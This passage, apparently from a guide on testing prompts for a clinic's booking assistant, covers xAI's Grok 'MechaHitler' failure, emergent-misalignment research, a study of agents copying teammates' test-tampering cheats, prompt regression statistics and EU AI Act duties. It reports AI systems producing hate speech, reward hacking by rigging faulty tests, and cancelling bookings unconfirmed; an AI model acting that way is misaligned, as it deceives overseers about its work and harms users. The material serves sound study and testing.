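The July failure is more instructive because xAI identified the prompt lines it blamed. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code around the model put discarded instructions back into Grok's prompt. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

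To find the cause, xAI used *ablation*, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company blamed three instructions:

- Speak bluntly, even if that offends the politically correct.
- Pick up a post's tone, context and language, and answer in the same way.
- Reply like a human, keep it engaging, and don't repeat what the post already contains.

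None of these instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or extremism. According to xAI, they led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values in some conversations, and to reinforce views that users had already expressed, including hate speech in the same thread. Reflecting the tone of a post is harmless when the post is about baseball, but in a thread full of hate speech it means producing more hate speech, so tests with only polite posts would have missed the problem.

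xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Its account still leaves some doubt about the cause, because the company had also changed the prompt deliberately at around the same time. The new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI's statement gives no failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell whether these newer instructions contributed. Willison also found that the line about offending people was missing from the history of prompts that xAI had published. The company was updating that history by hand, so the published prompt wasn't a dependable record of what the model received.

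Deliberate edits can have broad effects too. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests showing that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Most of the changes came from short instructions such as "be politically incorrect". Grok's answers still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A general instruction can therefore change answers on many subjects it doesn't mention, though not necessarily to the same degree.

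The July failure also affected xAI's next model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by editing the prompt again to tell Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

Worked examples can also have unintended effects. Researchers first saw this in fine-tuning and called it *emergent misalignment*. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model may praise dictators or recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappears if the training data presents the same code as material for a security course. It therefore seems to depend more on what the examples imply about the writer's intentions than on the code.

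*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of activity in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%, with no change to the weights.

A prompt might also bring out this tendency if the model already has it. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that a prompt containing narrow harmful examples led models to misbehave on unrelated questions. Examples in a prompt can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training. A clinic that pastes old replies into its prompt should therefore check more than their format, because the model could also pick up a careless attitude to patients from them.

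### Learning to cheat from a teammate

When agents work in teams, each agent's work can end up in the others' prompts, where it serves as an example that no prompt author chose. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

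Teams shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These results are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
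| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The 94% figure comes from live teams and could be too high, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Vaid ruled this out as the main cause by planting a cheat in the record, so that the experiment determined which agents saw it. Of 84 agents that saw the planted cheat marked as accepted, 81 cheated.

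Adding one sentence had a large effect even when agents had no example to copy. Four of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty, but 30 of 68 lone agents did when they also read that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. The sentence only describes how the software works, and the instructions still banned cheating. A prompt author could easily add such a sentence for clarity.

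Vaid considers whether agents copy the cheat because the accepted label works as permission or because the record shows them how to do it. Both seem to play a part. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But even with that line in the record, most agents still copied the cheat.

Warnings worked well only when the record didn't show the cheat as accepted. If the record didn't label the cheat, a chat warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a later experiment, 82% cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was only 39% when a fresh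 agent took over with just written notes, so starting a new conversation may remove much of the influence.

With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because every task contained a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. They do show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team. If several agents shared the clinic's calendar, a log entry showing that one had cancelled a booking without confirmation, and that the calendar had accepted it, might influence the others.

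### Testing an edit

A prompt author can't predict these effects by rereading the prompt. The alternative is to run the same tests before and after every change:

1. Collect about 30 patient messages and write down what should happen in each case. Cover every rule, not only the one that has changed, and include angry, confused and manipulative patients.
2. Run each message ten times with the current prompt, using a copy of the calendar so that no real appointments disappear.
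3. Change one thing in the prompt and run the whole set again.
4. Keep the old prompt in service until the new one passes. When a real conversation goes wrong, add it to the set.

A program can check whether the assistant deleted a booking without confirmation, but a person has to read at least some of the replies to check whether they give medical advice.

Suppose all 300 runs pass. If the assistant has a failure rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

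(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%, so 300 runs without a failure are good evidence that the assistant fails less than about 1% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, an assistant that handles 50 conversations a day would still fail about once every two days.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 conversations |
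|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%, so the other 299 runs would still be useful evidence.

Ten runs of 30 messages aren't 300 independent trials, however. As Vasileva found with lists of rules, a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. If two runs of the same message had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs would provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, and the limit would be about 5%. Running 300 different messages once each gives better evidence of the overall failure rate, while repeats show which messages fail only occasionally. Either way, the limit applies only to the kinds of message in the test. If they are all polite requests for a check-up, the test doesn't measure how the model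 responds to a patient who is trying to get someone else's appointment times.

Small differences between two prompts are even harder to detect. Suppose the old prompt fails three times in 300 independent runs and the new one fails six times. If the prompts were equally good, chance alone would split nine failures at least this unevenly about half the time. The receptionist should read the six failures rather than compare the totals. If all six involve reassurance about symptoms, the new line about friendliness is the obvious thing to suspect. Removing it and rerunning those messages would be a small ablation of the kind xAI carried out.

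Removing one line at a time can miss a problem that two lines each cause separately, because the behaviour continues when only one is removed. Testing every combination of three suspect lines takes eight versions of the prompt, but testing every combination of ten takes 1,024. It is easier to add lines one at a time and test after each. The receptionist should also set some messages aside for a final check, because after many rounds of editing the prompt may work better on the regular test messages than on messages from real patients.

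### When nobody has edited the prompt

The test results apply to one combination of prompt, model and software, so the clinic's supplier needs to rerun all the tests when it replaces GPT-5. xAI's July failure began with a code update that changed what went into the prompt, so testing the text the staff intended to use would not have revealed the problem. The supplier should therefore save the complete text that reaches the model, including tool descriptions and anything the software adds, and repeat the tests whenever that text changes.

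A short nightly test can catch large changes that nobody announced. If an update raised the failure rate to 10%, a run of 30 different messages would have about a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 26% on any given night, so the full set is still necessary after a known change.

### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

If the clinic is in the European Union, the AI Act affects who has to do this checking. The Act distinguishes a *provider*, which develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses one for its work. Providers of *high-risk* systems have the heaviest duties, including managing risk, keeping technical documentation, providing for human oversight, and meeting requirements for accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk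 uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or denies people credit. Booking dental appointments resembles none of these, but software that assesses how urgently a patient needs care could come closer, because the high-risk rules also cover some medical devices.

A deployer can become a provider just by writing a prompt. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page applies a provider's duties to anyone who changes an existing system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist. In Schnurr's reading, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the purpose, even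 though it made no technical change to the original system. By the same reasoning, the clinic could take on a provider's duties if it gave a general-purpose assistant a new instruction to rank applicants for a hygienist's job.

Other cases are less clear. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and perhaps to compare candidates' skills. If such uses counted, many ordinary employers would become providers. An agent with access to a company's systems might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Article 25 fits this case poorly because it assumes that someone decided to change the purpose.

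The original company's documents also affect who is responsible. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. If the exclusion is clear and consistent, a customer who builds a recruiting tool anyway changes the system's purpose and becomes the provider.

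Normally, the original provider must then help the new one with documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The amended Article 25 removes this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Someone who ignores such a clause could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information that would help meet them. The supplier should check the model company's terms for such a clause before it offers the clinic a recruiting feature. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

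### Changing a model and changing its purpose

Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose *models*, such as the language model underneath the clinic's assistant. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* stresses that the provider of a model and the provider of a system can be different companies.

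The FAQ doesn't mention prompting, but the measure seems to exclude it because writing a prompt of any length uses no training compute and leaves the weights unchanged. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the legal test is whether the model has changed significantly, which the Commission judges case by case, and that exceeding the threshold of a third of the compute only creates a presumption that it has. A prompt author is still very unlikely to become a model provider, but can become the provider of a high-risk system by writing one paragraph about job applicants.

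A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. According to Schnurr, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities could qualify, while a supplier's switch to a newer model is an open case that depends on what was foreseen in the original assessment. A provider that expects to edit its prompt often should therefore describe those edits, and the tests that will follow them, in the first assessment.

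### The dates now in force

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 25 is in the third. The dates below also draw on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

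| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Someone who writes a prompt that turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool doesn't yet take on a provider's duties under Article 25, but will if the tool is still in use and covered by the rules at the end of next year. The duty to inform people already applies. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) assigns it to providers, so the supplier should build the notice into the website rather than rely on a line in the receptionist's prompt.

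The high-risk requirements don't apply to an ordinary booking assistant, so the clinic and its supplier should agree in their contract who tests it. The receptionist knows what a good reply looks like and can write the test messages. The supplier can run the tests before patients use a new version, since it knows when the model or software changes.
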